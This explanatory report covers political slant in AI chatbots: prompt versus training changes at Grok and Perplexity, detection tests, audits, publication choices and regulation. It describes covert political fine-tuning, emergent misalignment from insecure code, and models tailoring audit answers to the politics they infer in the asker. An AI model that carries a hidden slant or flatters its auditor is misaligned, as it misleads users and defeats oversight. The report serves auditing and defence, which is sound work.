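Retraining is harder to establish. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who controls xAI, announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and to retrain the model on the result. The announcement doesn't show that the retraining happened or that it changed Grok's politics. The later test in which Grok picked the Republican in most midterm races doesn't show this either, because pretraining data, a prompt or deliberate political training could all produce the same choices.

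In February 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, released R1 1776 and announced that it had made the model by retraining DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to change its political answers. The original tended to avoid subjects such as Tiananmen Square or to repeat the Chinese government's position. Perplexity said that experts had identified about 300 topics censored in China, and that it had trained the model on factual answers to some 40,000 prompts about them. It also said that the model's reasoning ability was unchanged.

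Perplexity described this as removing censorship, which is fair for a question such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. On the status of Taiwan, it is harder to distinguish removing one government's position from adding another's. The experiments on transfer also suggest that training on 300 topics could have shifted the model's stance on other topics. This is an inference, because those experiments used different models and Perplexity's own tests concerned censorship and reasoning.

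Judging by these cases, developers seem to change deployed chatbots more often through prompts than through training, but that may be because prompt changes are easier to catch. A new prompt takes effect within minutes, often with crude results, and users can sometimes get the chatbot to reveal it. A change in training arrives in a new model version with hundreds of other changes, and only the developer knows what the data contained.

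### Checks on data and models

Reviewers can first catch a political slant by checking the data before training, but automated moderation can miss it. Human reviewers can miss it too if they judge each example separately, because one defensible answer in favour of lower taxes is no reason for concern. They need to count how many examples in the whole set favour each side, and the reviewers should preferably have differing political views.

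Few-shot prompting can also preview a slant, though it would have missed nearly all of the rightward spread from economics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tested the method on two datasets from other research. For a model trained to claim that it was conscious, the preview came close to the real effect (27.4% against 31.5% on the researchers' measure). For the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, the preview showed no broad misbehaviour. The paper counts this as correct, on the grounds that a prompt can't override safety training, but a company that relied on the preview as a safety check would have wrongly concluded that the data was safe.

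Testing the finished model against the original is more reliable. The test questions should cover subjects that the training data left out, and a copy trained on neutral text should serve as a control. Standard ability tests, such as school mathematics, don't reveal the slant, because slanted models do about as well on them as before. Methods such as InhibitFT limit how far a stance spreads but don't prevent the model from learning it.

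Wachter and colleagues built their 105-prompt test specifically to detect political fine-tuning. Eight experts and peers reviewed the prompts, and the researchers then collected 105 sets of answers from each of six models. The clearest signal was how often a model declined to take a position:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Trained on liberal text | 0.4% | 3.5% |
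| Trained on conservative text | 1.7% | 12.6% |

A sudden fall in refusals is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check. It doesn't prove a slant, because the experiment had no copy trained on neutral text, and fine-tuning of any kind might make a model less cautious. The researchers also calibrated and evaluated the test on the same six models, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar model is unknown. They describe the work as a pilot that covers only American politics in English. The test could miss a model that still declined to give its opinion but slanted its explanations, because such a model would look much like the original at this stage.

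An outside auditor usually can't see the original model or the training data. Velez and colleagues argue that audits can work anyway, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, and an auditor who repeats the same questions every month can spot a change. This argument is good for a slant that affects everyone but weaker if the answers depend on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, models had to say which answer the person asking a standard audit question wanted to hear, and they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. An auditor who never poses as a conservative may therefore mistake answers tailored to the auditor for a fixed stance.

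Audits should also vary how much background the question gives. Barmettler gave models each Swiss referendum as a short summary, as a summary with factual detail, and as the full official text with the arguments for and against. Most audits use only something like the short summary. An auditor who finds a slant through the chat window can't tell whether it came from training or from a hidden prompt. With an open model, the auditor can easily check by running it without one.

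### What researchers choose to publish

Researchers who build partisan models have to decide how much to release, and the four main examples differ:

| Study | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions and code | The left-leaning and right-leaning answers |
| Weeber and colleagues | Code and the models' test responses | The trained models |
| *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* | Training data and test questions | The trained weights and any online access to the models |
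| *PoliTune* | Code and data | — |

None of these choices would stop a determined person. Chen and colleagues withhold the answers but describe how they generated them, and a current model could write a new set in a day. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* withholds the weights, but its datasets contain at most a few hundred examples each, and anyone who can pay for fine-tuning could use them to make a similar model. Withholding mainly deters people who want a ready-made dataset or model and won't make their own.

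Withholding data and models also hinders people who work on defences. Wachter and colleagues had to train their own liberal and conservative models before they could calibrate a detector, and a shared collection of such models would save the next team that work. Weeber and colleagues published every test response, a reasonable compromise because others can recheck the measurements without getting a model to deploy. Most sets of contrasting pairs are small and easy to recreate, so publishing them probably helps defenders more than anyone else. The case for withholding is stronger for a capable, ready-to-run model that its users could pass off as neutral.

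### Rules on political slant

The most direct US rule covers only what the federal government buys. President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

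The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested. They must also ask for a way to report answers that break the principles.

The order is poorly suited to slants that come from training. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, and it directs agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable. A system prompt doesn't show a trained stance, so only the test results would help, and those depend on the choice of test. The word "intentionally" also excludes a company whose business data slanted its model by accident. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the left, and it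 gives no equivalent from the right. A vendor could reasonably conclude that a leftward slant carries more legal risk and overcorrect.

The European Union's AI Act applies to private products as well. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a covertly slanted chatbot, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the harm, which would be difficult if the effect were as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

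By contrast, China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer may need to train a political stance into its model to comply.

Company policies fill some of the gaps, but companies may not enforce them. When Wachter and colleagues reviewed these policies in early 2025, OpenAI banned political campaigning with its models, but its moderation tool did not check for it. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 did not list campaigning as a prohibited use. Even a strict policy is hard to enforce on an open model, because the developer can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.
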